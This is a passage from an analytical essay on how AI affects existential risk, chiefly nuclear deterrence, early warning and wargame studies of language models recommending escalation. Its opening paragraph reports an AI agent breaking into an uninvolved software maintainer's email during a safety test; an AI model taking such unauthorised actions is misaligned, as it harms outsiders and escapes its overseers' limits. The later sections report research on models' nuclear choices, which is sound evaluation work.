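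Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design would not remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation or the need for experiments on people. This is a good reason to doubt that self-improving AI would quickly transform hospitals, but it is less reassuring about a system that seeks power without permission. The agent broke into a software maintainer's email during a safety test, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor would hope to discover such behaviour. But the maintainer was not involved in the test, so discovering the problem put an outsider at risk.

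Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They think the danger depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They find some encouragement in computer security, where automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. But they do not expect the transition to more capable AI to be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and governments have invested too little in resilience.

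### Different uses at different times

AI could lower total existential risk even if some of its uses raise it. If AI cut the risk from engineered pandemics by a quarter, from Ord's estimate of 3.3% to 2.5%, but tripled the risk from nuclear war, from 0.1% to 0.3%, total risk would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, making AI as a whole a security factor. The military uses responsible for the extra nuclear risk would still be risk factors, and giving them up would lower the total by another 0.2 points without reducing the protection against pandemics.

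It makes more sense to assess each use of AI separately, though the answer may still depend on the details. AI might improve the warnings that nuclear commanders receive, or persuade people to give up false beliefs, but similar systems could also rush the commanders or spread the falsehoods. A program that finds security flaws protects a large software company that can repair them within days, but it may endanger a small hospital that runs old software and has nobody to update it.

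AI's harms may also arrive before its benefits. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk a year for ten years, then removes 0.05 points a year for the following ninety. It adds one point in total and removes about 4.5, but the first decade is more dangerous than it would have been without AI, and an existential catastrophe in that decade would prevent the later benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory gives some reason to expect this order. Protective uses often require hospitals, utilities and governments to change how they work, which is slow, while a criminal can use a new model on the day of its release.

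Bioterrorism is partly an exception, because attackers also face delays. They need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so governments can reduce the danger by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whatever AI models can do. In computer security, developers can give defenders early access to a new model to repair flaws before attackers find them. Narayanan and Kapoor support this head start, but they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. That may be enough time to fix a web browser, but not to replace the software in every hospital.

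## Whether AI weakens nuclear deterrence

No country has used nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival, and many strategists attribute this partly to deterrence, the fear of retaliation. AI could weaken deterrence by helping one side find and destroy the other's weapons. It could also lead to a war that deterrence was supposed to prevent by misleading leaders about whether they are under attack or leaving them less time to check.

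### Why deterrence depends on a second strike

A country with second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* points out that both its weapons and the communications that carry the order to fire them have to survive. If two rivals both have this capability, neither gains by attacking first. A crisis is much more dangerous when one of them lacks it, because the stronger side may hope to disarm the weaker, and the weaker side may fire early to avoid losing its weapons.

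A disarming strike against a major nuclear power is nearly impossible today. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker does not know where all the enemy's launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and accurate enough to destroy every silo before the missiles inside launch. The article argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, both of the Carnegie Endowment, said in a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that this threat to deterrence matters more for global security than AI's effects on economies or conventional armies. They argue that as long as countries can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike, even a large lead in AI will not let one country dominate the rest. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*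 also concludes that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

A government that wrongly believes it is vulnerable may behave as dangerously as one that is. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a warning from RAND, an American research organisation, that surveillance systems combining drone footage, satellite data and social media posts might convince a country that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. The country might then put its missiles on higher alert or let junior officers launch them, and either step would make an accidental war more likely.

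### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile-carrying submarines are usually the most secure part of a large arsenal, because they can stay hidden underwater for long periods. To disarm a country that has them, an attacker would have to find every one. The table illustrates this for a country with eight submarines at sea, assuming an attacker has the same, independent chance of locating each.

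| Chance of locating each submarine | Chance of locating all eight | Chance that at least one stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 43% | 57% |
| 95% | 66% | 34% |

If a country has eight submarines at sea and an attacker finds each one independently, raising the chance of finding each from 50% to 90% makes the attacker about 110 times as likely to find them all. Sensors could therefore improve for years with little effect on deterrence, and then a further improvement could matter a great deal. Even at 95%, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine stays hidden, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

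In practice, the chances of finding each submarine are unlikely to be independent. Submarines of the same class make similar noises, and navies look for all of them with similar equipment, so an advance that exposes one will probably expose the rest. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, describes an earlier case of this. The first nuclear submarines escaped radar by staying submerged, but their reactors and steam machinery made a continuous noise. The American navy learned in exercises that passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, could pick up this noise from far away.

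Suppose there is an even chance that a new kind of sensor works. If it works, it finds each of a fleet's eight submarines with a probability of 95%, and if it fails, with a probability of 5%. The chance of finding any particular submarine is 50%, but the chance of finding all eight is about 33%, compared with 0.4% if the detections were independent. This dependence can also help the defender, since one good countermeasure may hide the whole fleet.

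An attacker would also have to destroy the submarines it located. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) treats search, detection, identification and continuous tracking as separate stages, each of which the defender can disrupt, for instance with jamming or decoys. The attacker would then have to hit every submarine almost simultaneously, before any of them fired. If it had a 95% chance of locating each submarine and a 90% chance of sinking each one it located, and these outcomes were independent, it would destroy all eight only about 29% of the time, and it would still face the missiles on land.

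The best published evidence suggests that submarines will remain hard to find for decades. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that most worry analysts, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only AI analysis of passive sonar offered a real improvement in detection, and a gradual one. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

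Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and explains the physical limits. A submarine's sound reaches a listener mixed with the constantly changing noise of the sea. An algorithm tuned to catch fainter signals will also raise more false alarms, and processing cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and a louder ocean. The range at which passive sonar can detect submarines seems to be shrinking even as the technology improves, and nuclear submarines occasionally collide because they are so hard to hear. Climate change may shorten this range further. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* reports modelling by NATO scientists in which warmer surface water bends sound downwards, sharply reducing sonar ranges in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

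Better sensors can also protect submarines. A navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast than in a distant ocean. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to home, so Stefanick expects them to use new sensors to detect American submarines that might hunt their missile submarines. The United States relies more on distance, because its missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. It also has fewer submarines to hunt with. It had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, shortly before it published a strategy that included attacking Soviet missile submarines, and 50 by 2022.

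Some signs point the other way. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned Chinese sensor network stretching from the seabed to space. Chinese researchers have also reported an AI system with a 95% detection rate, although DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the announcement may be psychological warfare. That figure can't be compared with the 95% in the table, because a real attacker would first have to get sensors close enough to every submarine.

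Sanchez's conclusion has limits too. It rests on unclassified research, according to an MIT seminar summary, and navies keep their best methods secret. It also covers only known technologies, whereas the concern in AI Frontiers is that AI-assisted research will produce better ones. AI's recent progress in mathematics and software makes this concern harder to dismiss, but better algorithms won't make the ocean quiet, and a navy would still have to build and install the sensors.

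Mobile missiles on land may be more exposed. Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI can now track moving targets by combining information from satellites, drones, hacked phones and other sources. Bracken compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers use to monitor their customers. Insurers can tell from driving patterns whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. A missile crew with regular habits might give itself away in the same way.

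Bracken also expects each improvement in tracking to provoke a countermeasure. Crews can vary their routes or use decoys, and a country can build more missiles. China is on course to grow its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). That expansion could make China's second strike more secure, but it could also feed an arms race.

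### Early warning and false alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly suspected a malfunction because the number of missiles was oddly small and ground radar had not detected them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) uses the episode to argue that people must keep making such judgements, since AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov had. It also argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning.

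A calculation with invented numbers shows how both could be true. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system catches 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1%. If AI cut false alarms by 90%, that chance would rise to about 9%. Most alarms would still be false, but officers who trusted the improved system might be more likely to believe one. If they became more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, the better system would increase the risk of war.

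Depp and Scharre call this excessive trust "automation bias" and doubt that keeping a human "in the loop" is enough to prevent it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the highly automated system they were supposed to control.

Confirmation from an independent source reduces the danger much more. If two systems each gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on the same day only once in 100 million days. A double alarm would then almost certainly be real. The United States already checks warnings with two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also use two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. Two copies of one model would add little, because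 they would tend to make the same mistakes. Developers would also struggle to train either system well, since there is very little real data on nuclear attacks.

The wording of a warning also matters. If a program detects a crew fueling a missile and reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. Reporting "preparing to launch" instead would state a conclusion that the evidence may not support.

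Other experts see some benefits. Messmer (*What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025) thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. Lin (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025) identifies uses further from the decision to launch, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Peters (*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, 2026) wants the American military to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

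### Less time to decide

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave commanders less time for judgement. AI could also give them more time by analysing satellite and radar data faster. Suppose a country would have 15 minutes' warning of an attack. If its analysts need ten minutes, its leaders have five to decide. AI that did the analysis in two minutes would give them 13. But if AI also helped the rival prepare an attack that came with only six minutes' warning, the leaders would have four minutes, one less than without AI.

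The Soviet Union tried to relieve this pressure in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it gave a relatively junior officer in a bunker the authority to launch. In theory, leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could take longer to decide whether a warning was real. Depp and Scharre think such systems make accidental nuclear war too easy. They would rather protect the ability to retaliate by strengthening the weapons and communications.

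### Cyber intrusion

An attacker might be able to disable a country's deterrent by breaking into the computers that carry orders to its missiles, without having to find the missiles. A third party could also use false information to start a war between two of its enemies. Governments already use cyber operations alongside conventional attacks. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States has acknowledged using cyber operations against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026.

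Nuclear command systems give attackers many possible entry points. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* counts over 100 separate command systems in the US Air Force alone, and many more military systems connect or could connect to them. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws in these systems, but a government that discovers one intruder may not know how many others it has missed. Even a failed intrusion could therefore make the government doubt that its orders would get through in a war.

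### Machine advice and too much information

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American troops prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's error, according to people familiar with the episode cited in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst had used the chatbot to help produce an intelligence report, and it misidentified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when officials looked into the report more closely and caught the mistake. Nobody was considering the use of nuclear weapons, but boarding a Chinese ship in error could start a crisis between two nuclear powers, even though the chatbot was not part of a nuclear command system.

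In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI could lead to nuclear war even if people nominally remain in charge. Warnings, images and reports can arrive faster than leaders can absorb them, and even accurate ones can mislead. In a hypothetical exercise they describe, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects preparations for an attack, but the launchers might have moved only to avoid being attacked.

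Slovic and Lin are also concerned about psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments on this with nearly 3,000 American adults. In one, participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner without further American troop deaths. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, only four percentage points more than the 27.6% in a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

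Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%, mostly because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. The experiment did not involve AI, and members of the public may not react as a president would, but it suggests that the list of options can change a decision even when all the information is accurate. Kimball worries that algorithms will write such lists for commanders under pressure. If they did, a program that recommended nothing could still make a nuclear strike more attractive by listing a much worse one beside it.

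Little is known about how much soldiers trust AI. Resnick Samotin (2026), of the United States Military Academy, notes that evidence on how militaries use its advice is limited. Some people distrust a machine even when it is right, which is the opposite of automation bias. In a nuclear crisis, an officer who ignored an AI's correct assessment that a warning was false could be as dangerous as one who believed a false warning.

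### Automating a threat

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten a rival. Threats against a country that can retaliate are hard to make credible, because carrying them out would probably be suicidal. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has a good chance of winning, because the other driver knows that he can no longer swerve. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer would similarly give up the ability to back down.

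*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against the invading forces. In one version, people keep control of Russia's nuclear weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch one automatically if it detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

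In the first experiment, in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz randomly assigned 800 members of the public to read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated threat rated Russian nuclear use an average of 12.3 percentage points more likely. They were also more inclined to back down, and 20% of them strongly opposed NATO strikes, compared with 10.9% of the other group. In both groups, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported the strikes.

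The second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, was a harder test because it left out a sentence stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, a third experiment presented both threats to 117 members of Parliament. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they did not find it significantly more credible. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), reports a difference in credibility of only about half a percentage point.

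Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that their evidence is somewhat inconsistent. The politicians' answers do not fit well with the theory that automated threats work mainly because people find them more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians might instead back down because they fear an accident. Automated threats may also work less well outside an experiment, because a real government would have to convince its rival that it had switched the system on and could not secretly override it.

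If automated threats work, some governments will be tempted to make them. Such a threat might make a rival back down and so prevent a war in that crisis. But it works by removing the person in Petrov's position, who could question a false alarm, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war for as long as the system stayed on.

### AI in nuclear systems now

Two years after their original article, Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Its nuclear projects continue, however, and include AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp also welcome modest progress towards agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, which China publicly endorsed in November 2024.

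Kimball is more alarmed, writing that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to conventional and nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also warns that AI is being integrated before the necessary safeguards exist. These accounts may be partly compatible, since the Pentagon could still be making steady progress on a low priority, and China or Russia could be moving faster. None describes a country that lets modern AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

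Secrecy makes it hard to know more. Senior Russian officials described Perimeter as "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018, but those descriptions leave it unclear whether the system uses modern AI. In the United States, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon seems to have no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. Futurism, which reports the remark, also quotes a senior official who said the administration supports human control.

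AI may already influence nuclear decisions indirectly. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon has used it for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. A rule about human control would not stop a chatbot's mistake from reaching a president deciding how to respond to a crisis, unless the rule also covered ordinary intelligence.

### Whether a nuclear war could be existential

Even if AI makes nuclear war more likely, such a war would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroyed humanity's potential. The explosions alone would probably not do that, because most of the world's land would escape them. Nuclear winter is a greater danger. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and the soot could block enough sunlight to cool the Earth for years. Harvests would shrink, and countries that import food could starve even if no bomb fell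 on them. Slovic and Lin also expect mass displacement and the collapse of healthcare and other services around the world.

Some climate models suggest that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill billions of people. The results depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which scientists dispute. Deaths would also depend on whether countries shared food, switched to hardier crops and stopped feeding grain to animals.

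Even if billions died, humanity would go extinct only if people also died out in places such as New Zealand, which is far from most likely targets and normally produces much more food than it needs. A collapse would be unrecoverable only if the survivors failed to rebuild over many centuries, even though they would still have books, tools and domesticated plants. Both outcomes seem unlikely, but there is little direct evidence about either because no society has been through anything comparable.

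If, for illustration, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century were 5%, Ord's estimate of one in a thousand would imply that about one such war in fifty would be existential. AI that raised the chance of war from 5% to 6% would then add 0.02 percentage points of existential risk. If one such war in five were existential, the same increase would add 0.2 points. Uncertainty about soot, famine and recovery can therefore affect the estimate as much as uncertainty about submarines or warning systems.

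Even a nuclear war that humanity could recover from might increase other existential risks, because the survivors would have fewer hospitals and laboratories for stopping an engineered pandemic.

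## What AI models do in simulated nuclear crises

Officials may ask a language model what to do in a nuclear crisis or how a rival will respond, even though few people want a model to decide whether to launch. To learn what models would recommend, researchers have placed them in simulated crises and recorded how often they choose force. The results vary widely because both the models and the tests differ.

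### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated conflicts among eight invented countries, all run by copies of the same model in each simulation. The study tested five models, which a Stanford HAI policy brief lists as Claude 2, Llama 2 and three versions of GPT. Most of them tended to escalate, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

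Max Lamparth, a member of that team, also led a 2024 study comparing models with people. National security experts and model-simulated players separately played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario considerably affected the models' choices. The human comparison is useful because players in any wargame know that nobody will die, so they may take risks they would avoid in real life. If people and models play the same game, its artificiality alone cannot explain the difference between them.

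### Two models in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a longer game against an opponent that could adapt. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

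On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed an "escalation ladder", an idea Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, starting with an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" and ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

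Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games and threatened a strategic strike, which would destroy cities, in 76%. The table shows the rates for each model.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
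| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons and won far more often in games with short deadlines. In games with no deadline except a 40-turn limit, it used these weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it used them every time and won 75%. In one scenario, whichever side held more territory after 15 turns would get a mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a tactical nuclear strike.

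Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. The scenarios with deadlines tended to have more frightening stakes. In one, the models read that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". A fairer test would add a deadline to a scenario and change nothing else.

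### How the rules rewarded force

The scoring also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats to destroy cities had much less effect on territory unless one side had already used a tactical nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more powerful. The models did not see the numbers behind the escalation ladder, but they could see the results of each turn's actions.

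A nuclear strike could end the game before its victim could retaliate. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides launched full strategic attacks on the same turn. The game therefore left out much of the deterrent effect of a second strike.

Payne also included accidents to represent technical failures and unauthorised actions. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one, up to three rungs higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and points out that accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, in the scenario that called for decisive nuclear action.

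News coverage gave a simpler impression, as in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something higher on the escalation ladder in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with Payne's figure of nuclear use in 95% of games, because an average game contained about 31 decisions and one such action was enough for a game to count. The 95% may also include some games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, since it covers every action from tactical use upwards and two of those higher rungs are threats.

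The rules cannot explain all of the models' behavior. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario under the same rules, the game escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Payne's study is therefore better evidence that models differ than that AI in general would use nuclear weapons in most crises. But 21 games are too few to establish many of these differences firmly.

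### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, used much shorter tests and many more of them. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. About half were crises in which a country had to decide whether to escalate. The rest concerned arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another country tries to build them.

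Jensen and colleagues varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that made the situation sound more desperate. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 responses, with the options shuffled each time. In the crises, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers did not mark any answer as correct. They mainly measured how often a model chose either nuclear option.

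The share of responses that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these responses were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Every model chose "no escalation" more often than any other option. A model answering at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40% of the time and nuclear use 20% of the time.

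A nuclear threat is not always reckless. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. Gemini recommended threatening nuclear retaliation if the attacks continued, and rejected a first strike as disproportionate. Many human strategists might give the same advice. Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to people, so their results cannot show whether models are more or less aggressive than a government's existing advisers.

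The models' answers were often inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official might receive a recommendation to threaten nuclear war while a colleague who asked the same question might not. GLM and DeepSeek, the two models that chose nuclear options most often, were also the least consistent. Gemini was the most consistent, but it recommended nuclear use most often.

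The models' choices also varied by country. On average, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The sentences about threats to national survival and possible nuclear strikes had less effect, raising the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

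Claude chose nuclear options in only 10% of crisis responses but declined to cooperate on arms control in 54%. The 54% figure may overstate its reluctance, because the models could only accept or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they offered to cooperate if certain conditions were met.

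### One model, very different results

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable, did little to restrain the models. Jensen and colleagues consider their results consistent with the taboo, because models almost never recommended nuclear use. Both studies conclude that models threaten nuclear war much more readily than they start one, and that a government's choice of model could matter a great deal.

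The two studies disagree partly because one counts games and the other counts individual answers. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, and each decision were independent, a game with 31 decisions would still have a 47% chance of including nuclear use. In a real game, the decisions are not independent because one side's escalation gives the other a reason to respond, and a benchmark of separate questions cannot capture this.

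A third study shows even more clearly that the test influences what models do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to make the last move in a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared directly.

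| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 0.01% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that launching always wins | 100% of runs in English |

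These figures show that GPT-5.2 can refuse to launch nuclear weapons almost every time or launch them every time, depending on what it has to do and how the task defines success. Averaging the figures to measure its general willingness to use nuclear weapons would make little sense.

Touchent was mainly interested in language. When its side was already winning and did not need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. In the winning scenario, it launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although it contained nothing about nuclear weapons. Most of the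 models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese.

These sensitivities make it hard to certify a model as safe for military advice. Jensen and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, and a government that used another language, different instructions or its own intelligence files might get different recommendations. New versions of a model could also behave differently, so results for one version may soon be out of date.

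### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that some games produce escalation by telling players to win. In their own game, a border crisis between two nuclear powers, they let the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was instead given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

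League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so it is unclear which difference kept the first two versions peaceful. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the way players choose moves. Repeating an existing test would not settle the question, because a biased game can give the same misleading result every time.

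*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more emphasis on training data. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public to make deterrence credible, while officials express more doubt in private. Models trained on published writing therefore learn mostly from the exaggerated statements. This explanation is plausible, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear use almost entirely in the benchmark.

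Both explanations may be right, since a goal of winning could bring out habits that a model learned from strategic writing. But they suggest different remedies. If the instructions cause escalation, a defence ministry could fix much of the problem by changing them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that two simple changes to a version of Rivera and colleagues' game required little expertise and showed promise in controlling escalation. The test used one small model without safety training, so the changes might work differently on the models governments are likely to use.

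### From a model's advice to a war

All these experiments measure what models choose, but a tendency to choose force would make war more likely only if several other things were true.

For the simulation results to apply to a real crisis, models would have to behave similarly when the stakes appeared real. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model that launches in a game, where the point is to win, might refuse to recommend a launch to an actual government. But a model could also behave better in a test than in a crisis its designers had not foreseen. No simulation can settle this, because any real crisis would involve documents, instructions and pressures that the simulation lacked.

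Officials would also have to consult the model and take its advice. Rivera and colleagues share the worry that people will rely on AI too readily, but none of these studies gave a model's recommendation to a person who then had to make a decision. Panda and Reddie stress that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis.

The advice would then have to recommend more force than the officials would have used without it. Checking this requires a comparison with human advisers. Only Lamparth's study made one, and it used older models and did not involve nuclear weapons. If a general already favours an attack, a model that agrees may change nothing, while one that recommends waiting could make war less likely.

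Finally, the extra force would have to lead to war rather than make the rival back down. In Payne's simulations, opponents usually responded to nuclear threats by holding firm or escalating, but they were models too, and the scoring penalized retreat. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* suggests that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals is unlikely to change how risky they consider escalation, though it could change how they respond.

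Some invented numbers illustrate how much these conditions matter. Suppose leaders consult a model in half of all serious crises, it recommends more force than their staff would in a fifth of those cases, and leaders follow that advice a quarter of the time. If each resulting escalation had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that would not otherwise have happened, the model would raise the chance of war by an average of a quarter of a percentage point per crisis. If it also recommended less force than the staff equally often, with equal influence, it might not raise the chance of war. Existing experiments provide some evidence about what the model would recommend, but almost none about how often leaders would follow its advice or what would happen if they did.

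Researchers could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning experienced officers to face the same simulated crisis with advice from a model, advice from a human or no advice, and comparing their decisions. They would also need to test wrong and inconsistent advice, because an officer who sees a model change its answer may stop trusting its advice, even advice to show restraint.

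## Whether AI makes war between great powers more likely

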